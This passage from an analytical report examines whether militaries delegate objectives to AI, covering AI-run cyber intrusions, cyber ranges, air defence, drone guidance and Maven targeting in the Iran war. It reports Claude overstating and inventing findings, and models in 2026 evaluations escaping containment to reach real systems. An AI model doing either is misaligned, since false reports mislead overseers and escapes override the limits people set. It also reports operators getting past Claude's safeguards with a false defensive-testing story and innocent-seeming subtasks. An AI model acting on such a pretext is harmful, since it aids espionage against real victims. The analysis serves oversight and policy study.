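Claude also made mistakes that gave the operators a reason to stay involved. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as when it reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, at least for the models of 2025. An agent that acted on its own false reports might lose more time than it saved by not waiting for human approval.

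The operators also had to deceive the agent. They told Claude it was doing defensive security tests and split the attack into tasks that each looked innocent, while the surrounding software kept track of the whole operation. The system therefore pursued espionage over many steps even though the model inside it had been given a false description of the work. The case fits the instrument premise fairly well, since the aim came from people throughout. But testing the model for hostile aims would not have revealed the system's purpose.

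Anthropic could see only what happened on its own service, and its report does not include the technical evidence outsiders would need to check the 80 to 90 per cent estimate. The company also sells AI for cyber defence, a use the report recommends. Even so, the campaign provides stronger evidence than any simulation does that a state-backed group will delegate most of an intrusion to AI.

### The UK's hardest simulated network

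Newer models need much less help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests them on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. One, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network that takes 32 steps to compromise. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten.

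By December two OpenAI models had beaten Zero Energy, a much harder range, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range has stronger security, and its builders did not plant a way in for the models to find. Constantin gives the details in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
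|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. No person helped them. This is level 4 behaviour over a long horizon, although in a simulation.

AISI's test conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended, and the network had no active defenders. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, which shows that it is reliable under those conditions, but the test did not measure how it would perform against a security team looking for it.

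The older evaluation results also show which kinds of task remain difficult. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports results on full attack scenarios, which require a model to plan, adapt and recover from failures. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate on these was 59 per cent, up from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate set of challenges on real software and hardware, neither model solved any at the hardest level.

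An intrusion can consist of thousands of actions that are too fast for people and still leave time for people to make the most important decisions. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, short enough to finish overnight before a daytime security team arrives, but a team on night duty would have hours to notice it. If an operator had approved five steps in a median run and spent ten minutes on each, the attack would have taken about 5 per cent longer.

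A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating, and AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support it. A commander who wanted to delegate a whole intrusion would now have a commercial model capable of attempting it.

### How quickly long tasks have come within reach

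METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. This is different from how long the model operates between human decisions. A model might finish a task that would take a person 20 hours in one hour, or an armed force might make it stop for approval every ten minutes.

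The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year at that rate. The tasks are mostly software work with answers a computer can check, not attacks on defended networks, but finding a way through a network draws on many of the same skills.

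Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. A model whose time horizon rose from three minutes to 30 therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rose from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes early progress less impressive than it looked, but it has little bearing on the growth since March 2025, which began above 30 minutes.

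An agent that fails half the time is too unreliable for many military uses, but an attacker with 20 possible targets can still succeed with it, as long as the failures do not alert the other targets. The same agent would be disastrous for a defender if it broke half of the 20 essential servers it was meant to repair.

### Reactions for defence, persistence for attack

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports an argument from Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that automated tools work well when there is a clear sign of success, which attacks usually give and defence often lacks. A failed attack may have no consequences for the attacker, but defenders act on live systems that people depend on, and a faulty repair can cut off a company's remote access just as an attack would. Chismon therefore thinks a person has to weigh each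 defensive action and take responsibility for it.

An attacker who can retry failed steps is much more likely to complete an intrusion. Suppose an intrusion has 32 steps and each works 90 per cent of the time. An attacker who gives up at the first failure completes the intrusion only 3 per cent of the time. If the attacker retries each failed step once, the chance of passing each step rises to 99 per cent and the chance of completing the intrusion to 72 per cent. A fixed script can repeat a step, but when a step keeps failing for the same reason, only a system that can find another approach gains much from trying again.

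Active defenders reduce that advantage. If every attempt carries a 2 per cent chance of discovery, and discovery ends the attack, an intruder making about 35 attempts escapes notice only half the time. AISI's results would therefore probably be worse with a security team on duty. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC finds the agents attackers use today noisy and easy to detect, though future versions may be stealthier.

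Defence needs speed more often than attack does, but usually for narrow actions. When a laptop starts encrypting hundreds of files a second, a rule can disconnect it at once. If the rule is wrong, one employee loses an hour's work, and a technician can reconnect the machine. Such a rule resembles the Phalanx more than the supply-route agent. The division between attack and defence is not complete, however, because searching a large network for intruders is also a long task with many dependent steps. Britain plans to use agents for this kind of work in Cyber Shield, a project to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and essential services.

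### Speed, scale or skilled labour

The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. It says the agents work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn at once from their failures and cost little to run in large numbers. Only the first of these advantages is speed, and it means finding a weakness sooner, not reacting faster than an enemy commander. The NCSC also found that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, likewise expects more attacks because criminals and states can now exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale.

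Cost explains much of this. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168, which would pay a security specialist for less than two hours at an assumed wage of $100 an hour. A real operation would cost more, because this figure covers only the use of the model. Still, a state with 50 skilled hackers could attempt far more intrusions if they supervised agents instead of typing commands themselves, even if the agents worked no faster than people.

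Speed matters more when an attacker and a defender are racing over the same flaw. If a company needs a week to install a patch and an agent needs an hour to exploit the flaw, the agent has almost the whole week to use it. A human attacker who needs two days still has five. The agent's speed helps most when the defender is also fast, so rapid automated patching could lead attackers to seek more speed, and faster attacks could lead defenders to do the same.

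### What military cyber commands want

US Cyber Command officially cites speed as a reason for adopting AI. Its budget request, quoted in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026), calls for AI that helps operators respond to threats "faster than human operators alone can achieve" and process large amounts of data. The command requested $138 million for its main AI effort in fiscal 2027, up from $5 million a year earlier. This is strong evidence of demand for AI, but the request describes tools that help human operators, which could range from alarms to agents.

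Brigadier General Reid Novotny, then the command's AI chief, ruled out complete autonomy in April. He said in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* that the command "would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool", although it was testing different degrees of oversight. This still allows considerable autonomy, because an officer who launches an agent, watches a summary of its work and can recall it is on the loop rather than out of it, however many steps the agent takes by itself.

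Army Cyber Command, the Army's part of the force, already uses agents for defence. Its head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, told DefenseScoop in August that 17 agentic elements search the Pentagon's networks every day. Staff meet daily to set limits for the agents and decide which risks a person should handle. By October the command had mapped out an entire cyber protection team of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Human teams are scarce and expensive, so replacing their roles with agents one by one seems to reflect a shortage of skilled people at least as much as a need for faster reactions.

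Another programme, ECHOTRIBBLE, is mainly for attack and comes closer to what the claim about agentic AI predicts. Documents that Biddle obtained for *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (2026) show that Army Cyber Command is trying to build autonomous agents to hack its adversaries. Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), quotes a description for contractors of agents "designed to autonomously navigate infrastructures". The agents would move from device to device until they reached a target, then disable or delete it.

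An agent of this kind would have to find its own route through an unfamiliar network, so its developers would be seeking goal-directedness deliberately, not acquiring it by accident from a commercial supplier. Biddle writes that soldiers have done most of this work until now, which suggests that saving labour is one motive. The programme is still at an early stage, and it is unclear from the quoted passages whether a person would approve the final action. The command did not answer questions about how it would prevent accidental damage.

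### Approval where effects may spread

Cyber operations described as "non-lethal" can still cause serious accidental damage, because military targets share software and networks with civilians. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program, through Ukrainian accounting software. It spread around the world within hours, crippled companies such as the shipping line Maersk and caused damage that the White House estimated at about $10 billion. NotPetya spread automatically, without any ability to plan or reason, and so quickly that a person could have prevented the worst of the damage only before its release.

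A good agent might do less damage than a simple worm, since it could recognise that it had entered a hospital's network and leave. It might also find routes out of the target network that the worm would miss. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Evaluators try to contain the models, whereas an offensive programme would want them to get through barriers.

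Chismon's blog post offers five tests for deciding which defensive actions to automate. They are just as useful for attacks.

| Test | Disconnecting one laptop | Crossing a foreign network to disable a server |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | One machine | Any network that the agent can enter |
| Impact | One person stops work | Everything that depends on the server may stop |
| Criticality | Usually low | May include a hospital or power supply |
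| Predictability | High, because the action is fixed | Low, because the agent chooses the route |
| Reversibility | A technician reconnects the laptop | The attacker may be unable to restore the server |

By these tests, a commander could let an agent explore a network within set limits but require approval before it entered a new one or damaged anything. The 2025 espionage campaign had checkpoints of roughly this kind, and they slowed it only slightly. Waiting is also easier than in missile defence, because an intruder that has gone unnoticed for a month can often wait another hour for an officer to decide.

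Some operations would not allow that, because the defender might be about to discover the agent, or the agent might be inside a network with no connection to its operators. The operators could then set limits before launch, as Stuxnet's developers did. Stuxnet spread to tens of thousands of computers beyond its target, but it did damage only where it found a particular arrangement of industrial equipment, and it was programmed to stop spreading after a set date. Such limits are easier to write for a known target. An agent sent because nobody knows what the network contains would have to work out for itself which systems to leave alone.

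## What has been delegated in combat

Air defence is the oldest case of armed forces letting machines use lethal force, and few other kinds of fighting give people so little time. Since the 1980s, naval crews have had to decide what a ship's gun may shoot at before switching it to automatic. If speed alone led commanders to hand over objectives, they should have done so first in air defence.

### Automatic air defence

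An anti-ship missile such as the French Exocet skims the sea at about 315 metres a second. A ship's radar may detect it 25 kilometres away, about 80 seconds before impact. The Phalanx gun can hit it only in the last 1.5 kilometres or so, which the missile covers in about five seconds.

A crew can set the Phalanx to manual, so that an operator has to press a button before it fires at a tracked target. In automatic mode it fires at anything that meets its criteria for speed and course. Aegis, the US Navy's combination of radar, computers and missiles for defending a group of ships, has more settings. Officers write rules that describe a threat by features such as its speed, height and heading. A person usually orders the launch, but in the most automatic setting the ship fires at whatever matches a rule unless someone stops it. The Patriot, a land-based missile battery, has a semi-automatic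 mode in which an operator approves each launch and an automatic mode in which the operator can only veto launches.

These systems mostly give fixed responses (level 1). Aegis reaches level 2 (choices within one task) when it chooses which of several missiles to engage first. A crew may leave an automatic mode on for hours, but each engagement is over quickly and the next one starts afresh.

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx, an automatic gun, was on standby and never fired. The crew had known about the aircraft for about an hour, but Iraq was not an enemy and they did not expect an attack. The Stark is the standard example of the danger of not reacting, but the gun could have helped only if someone had taken it off standby, and that decision depended on judging what the Iraqi pilot intended.

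In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had the Aegis combat system, but its captain decided to fire, about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the aircraft as a possible threat. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the data Aegis recorded showed it climbing and transmitting a civilian code. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) notes that later investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel.

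Aegis measured the airliner's altitude correctly, but that does not mean it should have made the decision whether to fire. The airliner did not answer the ship's warnings, and a rule to fire at any unresponsive aircraft on that course would have killed the same people. The ship's crew needed help interpreting what they saw, and a clearer display of the aircraft's altitude might have been enough.

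During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile crews trusted their system too much. One battery classified a British Tornado as a missile homing in on its radar. The crew could not check with headquarters because their communications equipment had not arrived. They fired and killed both airmen. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, an officer had ordered the launchers made ready but had not ordered anyone to fire, and the battery launched because it was in automatic mode.

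A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that crews had learned to trust the Patriot's software, and that its largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. But in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, there were about 41,000 allied flights and only nine ballistic missiles for the Patriots to engage. Even if the system mistook only one allied flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. The task force recommended giving operators more control.

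The Phalanx has also hit friendly forces by mistake. In 1991 one on the USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of chaff, the metal strips that ships release to confuse missiles, and hit the battleship USS Missouri. In 1996 a Japanese ship's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target, though the crew survived. The gun is still used for the job the Navy bought it to do more than 40 years before January 2024, when the destroyer USS Gravely used one to shoot down a Houthi missile about a mile away.

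This history counts against the strong claim that time pressure leads to goal-directed machines. Navies and armies had strong reasons to delegate, and they delegated short reactions that people had defined in advance. When those reactions killed the wrong people, the remedy was better displays, better training or more human control. No working planning agent was available for most of this period, which partly explains why none was used. But a better planner would have been of little use in the last five seconds of an Exocet's flight. It might have helped officers on the Stark or the Vincennes interpret an aircraft's behaviour, and the officers on both ships had minutes to do that.

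### Drones that finish the attack alone

Most small attack drones in Ukraine depend on a pilot who watches video from the drone's camera. The radio link tends to fail near the end of the attack, when the drone drops low enough for trees and buildings to block the signal and comes within range of jammers protecting the target. A drone might be lost in the last few hundred metres of a ten-kilometre flight.

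*Terminal guidance* is software that steers a drone over the last stretch of its flight to a target. The pilot finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen. A small computer on the drone picks out the same shape in each video frame and steers to keep it in the centre. If the link fails, the drone carries on towards the vehicle the pilot chose. At 100 kilometres an hour, the last 500 metres take 18 seconds, so the drone acts alone for less than half a minute after the pilot has chosen the target.

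Jamming explains this kind of delegation better than speed does. Pilots can steer a drone through those 18 seconds by hand, and they do so whenever the signal lasts. The rapid spread of drones controlled through a long fibre-optic cable is good evidence of this, because the cable is immune to radio jamming and leaves the pilot in control until impact. Armies that wanted machines to make the decisions would have little use for it. Terminal guidance is still in demand because the cable adds weight and can snag or break, but the two are alternative solutions to the same problem.

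In the best-known estimate, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance could raise hit rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. These figures do not come from a controlled test. Units may give the better drones to better pilots or use them on easier targets, and much of the information comes from people who develop or promote the technology. A Ukrainian drone developer interviewed in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gave a less favourable estimate, saying that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets.

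Terminal guidance would be worth buying on either estimate. If a drone costs $500 and hits 15 per cent of the time, each hit costs about $3,300. Adding $100 of guidance would cut that to $800 at a 75 per cent hit rate, or about $1,300 at 45 per cent. It would lower the cost per hit at any hit rate above 18 per cent. It would also help an army short of pilots, because each pilot would fly fewer missions for the same number of hits.

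Use of AI-guided drones was still limited when the best counts appeared. According to Bondar, Ukraine bought nearly two million drones in 2024, of which about 10,000, or 0.5 per cent, had AI guidance. In July 2025 the American-German company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits, which would have equipped less than 2 per cent of the previous year's drones. Production has since grown. In May 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* that Ukraine now makes millions of drones a year, many for less than $1,000 each. He did not say how many could guide themselves.

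Letting the drone choose the target is a larger step. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets with AI on board. The claim came from examining captured drones, which can establish what computer a drone carries but is weaker evidence of how often it attacks targets that no person chose. Even if the description is right, a drone that patrols a small area for something shaped like a truck is still making choices within one task. It acts on its own for minutes rather than seconds, and the risk to civilians is much greater, but it has little to plan.

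Coordinated groups of drones come closer to goal-directedness. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with one reconnaissance drone and two carrying bombs. People set the target area and authorised the attack, and the drones worked out between them when each should strike. Three people could run a mission that would otherwise have needed nine. This saved labour, as in Olsen and Wood's experiments with robots in mazes, but it did not require the drones to react faster than their pilots could.

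Interceptor drones are a partial exception. An interceptor chasing a fast attack drone may have only a moment to correct its course, so terminal guidance helps even when the link is perfect. The Phalanx is automated for the same reason, though its targets are faster.

### Target lists for the war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a large air campaign against Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. US Central Command, responsible for American forces in the Middle East, used Palantir's Maven Smart System to help choose targets and plan strikes. Partial counts showing the pace are available for the first day (Al-Monitor, 2026), the first 96 hours (a sworn declaration by Stanley, quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*), the first 11 days (Harding, 2026, *AI at war in Iran*) and the first 38 days (the White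 House's total, reported in Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Al-Monitor also gives CSIS's estimate of the rate after the first day.

| Period | Reported number | Daily average |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 targets | 1,000 |
| First 96 hours | 2,000 targets struck with the use of AI | 500 |
| First 11 days | 5,500 strikes | 500 |
| After three weeks | – | 300 to 500 |
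| First 38 days | More than 13,000 targets | 342 |

Some of these figures count strikes and others count targets, so they are not exactly comparable. They still show that the campaign was fastest on its first day, which planners had the most time to prepare for.

According to Klare, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It then identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and drafted a course of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. A commander could go from finding a target to ordering a strike on one screen. After a strike, the system could review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes.

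That last function comes closest, in the Iran record, to pursuing an objective over many steps. If a commander approved every new list without reading it, Maven would in effect be running a campaign. Officials say this did not happen. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that a human always makes the final decision on what to strike and when. By that account, Maven worked at level 3, producing plans for human approval.

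Accounts of what Claude did inside Maven vary. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a model that quickly scans and summarises documents. Officials quoted in Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* said Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. According to Air Force Times, Claude also ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the largest role, with Claude suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

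These versions may partly describe different parts of one system, and Defense One (2026) cautions that Claude is only one component of Maven. But the versions imply different degrees of delegation. If Claude only summarises documents, an officer still decides what is worth attacking. Ranking 1,000 sites largely determines which ones the officer looks at first, and a drafted legal justification may discourage the officer from working out the law independently.

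Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". In the same statement, he said the time to synchronise targeting across the region had fallen from weeks to hours. Both claims could be true if the seconds refer to a step that software does alone and the hours include work by people. The figure in hours better measures how fast Central Command could act, and an officer could read a file in that time.

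The number of people needed may have fallen more than the time required. Stanley contrasted Maven with the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, when "scaling operations meant scaling people". Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left information unused because it had too few analysts. In exercises that Emelia Probasco of CSET described in 2024, a US Army corps aimed to have about 20 people using Maven match the work of a targeting staff of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

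The 2003 invasion of Iraq also makes the pace in Iran look less extraordinary. The US Air Force counted about 29,200 bombs and missiles used in roughly a month, or close to 1,000 a day. This is a rough comparison, because munitions are not the same as targets and many of them supported troops on the ground. But armed forces could evidently sustain a very intense air campaign without language models if they had enough staff.

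Faster targeting did not settle the war either. O'Connor reports that Cooper had told Washington by July that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers in November. A campaign that runs out of targets before it achieves its aim was not held back by its ability to find them. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

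### The strike on the Minab school

A missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab at around 10:45 a.m. local time, about an hour after the bombing began. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths. A preliminary US inquiry found that American forces were responsible.

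The school stood beside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. Satellite pictures from December 2025 show a walled-off school with people in front of the building, according to *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). An American analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, the analyst recorded them in a tool with no connection to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry in the database.

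There was a later chance to catch the mistake. Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after 'bypassed warnings'* cites a CNN report that senior officers received messages saying that intelligence on proposed targets was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The targets went onto the strike list anyway. US doctrine has a separate, optional process for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it remains unclear whether Central Command used it.

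Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, describe the compound as a *deliberate target*, which planners choose well in advance. Central Command has built its list of such targets over decades, and military lawyers examine it. People review the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack. On this account, people had years to find the mistake, and combat speed explains little of it.

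AI's role is less certain. According to the Oman Observer, US officials said that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources also blame people, and argue that software comparing old and new satellite pictures might have caught the error. But Klare writes that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, and O'Connor's summary of later press reports lists over-reliance on AI as a factor, along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings.

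Human and organisational failure is the better-supported explanation because the evidence about old data is much more specific than the evidence about AI. Maven could still have contributed. An officer may check a target less carefully because it appears on a modern screen among hundreds of others, with no sign that it rests on a seven-year-old picture. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI that only copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. If one target in 1,000 is a mistake, striking 13,000 targets produces 13 mistakes, while a slower campaign of 4,000 would produce four.

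A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the attack was indiscriminate and resulted from a reckless failure to verify the target (Rona, 2026, *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*). That finding holds whether or not software proposed the target, because people had the duty to verify it.

The likely remedy involves more AI. The Decoder mentions automated checks against public maps, which could flag a school for human review. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. A program that looks for schools near proposed targets needs no objective beyond each check, and speed would not be the reason to buy it. Buying it would be sensible, but would increase the military's dependence on AI without moving the military towards agents.

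### Whether approval still involves judgement

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) covers a congressional hearing in September at which witnesses argued that human approval may not be enough to ensure control as AI shortens the time available to intervene. The thousand targets on the first day in Iran, for example, averaged one every 86 seconds, which would hardly have given a single officer approving them one after another time to read the files.

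The pressure on review in Iran came from the volume of targets, and a commander can relieve it by assigning more reviewers or accepting fewer strikes. Several people can review targets at once. Giving each of 1,000 targets ten minutes would take 167 hours, or about 21 people working one eight-hour shift each, which is a small number for a campaign on this scale. Adding people would not help against an Exocet missile, because there are only five seconds in which to decide.

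Suitable reviewers may be hard to find. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 there were hardly enough people to fill the posts. Feldstein says the time operators have to review each package is now "exceedingly small".

The effect of shorter review times depends on how quickly accuracy falls. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. Officers who spend ten minutes on each target and catch 90 per cent of the errors would approve two wrong targets, while officers who spend one minute and catch 30 per cent would approve 14. A human approves every strike in both cases, so Cooper's assurance that a person makes the final decision would be true either way.

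Human reviewers need independent information as well as time. At Minab, according to Albergotti, reviewers with outdated records would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Ten minutes with a current photograph and an internet search might have saved the school, even if an extra hour with the same records might have changed nothing. Reviewers also have to be willing to disagree with the machine. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, quoted by Klare, worries that automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer recommends, could turn approval into a "mere formality".

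Maven's accuracy gives reviewers a reason to be sceptical. In US Army figures from 2024, it correctly identified objects such as tanks about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. These figures are weak evidence of its accuracy in Iran, because Palantir and the Pentagon have since changed the system, and recognising a tank is a different task from checking a fixed building. Even so, they show why a reviewer should be able to look at the original image as well as the label.

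Reports about Israel's war in Gaza describe a clearer case of humans approving targets in name only. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. At that rate, one person could approve all 37,000 in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. Another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to attack. The Israeli military disputed the account. It said that Lavender is a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence, and that analysts examine each target independently.

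If the officers' accounts are accurate, the army spent 20 seconds checking a name apparently because commanders wanted a large number of targets, not because combat demanded speed. According to the same report, the army often waited for suspects to return home before attacking them, so it had hours to make the check. This resembles what Uuk and colleagues call passive loss of control.

An armed force could test whether human approval of targets is more than a formality. It could secretly add 50 known errors, such as schools and hospitals, to 1,000 practice targets, then count how many the reviewers reject under different time limits. Rejection rates from real operations would be harder to interpret, because a 99 per cent acceptance rate could mean that the software is very good or that officers are not checking its proposals. Neither the Pentagon nor the Israeli military has published results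 from such a test.

### Seconds, signals and staff

Human control gave way for different reasons in the three bodies of experience.

| Case | What limited human control | What the machine did | Time between human decisions | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic air defence | Seconds before impact | Fired at objects that matched set criteria | Hours on watch, but seconds in each engagement | 1, sometimes 2 |
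| Ukrainian terminal guidance | Jamming and loss of signal | Steered to a target the pilot had marked | Usually under a minute | 2 |
| Drone groups | Too few pilots | Timed and shared out an attack within a set area | Minutes | 2 |
| Maven in Iran | Number of targets and shortage of analysts | Found, ranked and planned strikes for approval | Each strike, according to officials | 3 |

Speed was clearly the reason for delegation only in air defence, which involved the least planning. Maven did the most planning, and commanders used it where they had hours or days. Further down the table, the systems are more capable of planning and there is less need to act within seconds. This is what one would expect if the need for speed creates demand for systems that react quickly, while volume and staff shortages create demand for systems that plan.

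Maven's users valued speed because a mobile missile launcher may leave before a slow staff can act. Albergotti reports that AI in targeting is mostly designed for unknown or moving targets like this. An analyst who takes an hour to find the launcher is too slow, so software that takes a minute is useful. An officer can still spend a minute looking at the launcher, because the benefit comes from finding it sooner.

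The fear that rivals will remove people altogether does not necessarily point to agentic AI either. Ross Coffman, a retired US general, told Task & Purpose that America's adversaries were developing weapons that detect movement and fire automatically. Such weapons would seriously endanger anyone nearby, but as machines they are closer to landmines than to AI agents that could do a staff officer's work.

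In his May 2026 testimony to Congress, Stanley used the word "agent" mostly for office work. He said the Pentagon's general AI platform had deployed more than 60,000 agents, and gave as examples searching federal law and offering guidance on the law of armed conflict. US European Command is developing an "Agentic Warfighting" initiative, which Stanley described as using AI for decision-making and process automation. In its account of the war, the department described a shared display and faster analysis.

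### What outsiders cannot observe

This record has large gaps. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes that it is unclear exactly how American forces used Maven against Iran. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how well it performed. Central Command would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer whether AI had a role at Minab. Congress also had trouble finding out how AI was being used, as the title of NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* indicates.

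The investigation of the school strike might answer some of these questions. According to KEYT, lawmakers say the investigating officer submitted an initial report in April, but Central Command has kept it. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Until it does, nobody outside the Pentagon can check who approved the target, how long they spent on it or what their screen showed.

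Militaries may have secretly delegated more than anything described here. A cyber agent or an undersea vehicle might already be pursuing an objective for days without contact, and the public would probably learn of it only after an accident. The absence of confirmed level 4 systems in combat is therefore moderate evidence that militaries don't ordinarily use them, but only weak evidence that no secret programme does. Officials and suppliers also have reasons to exaggerate. Stanley was asking Congress for money when he said that Iran had proved the value of AI, and drone companies advertise hit rates for guidance that they sell.

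Even with complete records, the effect of AI would be hard to measure, because nobody fought the same campaign without it. The two sides in the Iran war were also too unequal to race each other to decide and strike first. American and Israeli forces could strike more than 1,000 targets in a day, while Iran had no similar means of striking back at their headquarters and airfields. A commander with that much superiority can usually wait ten minutes for a reviewer. The war therefore could not show whether a commander would wait when facing an enemy who could strike just as quickly.
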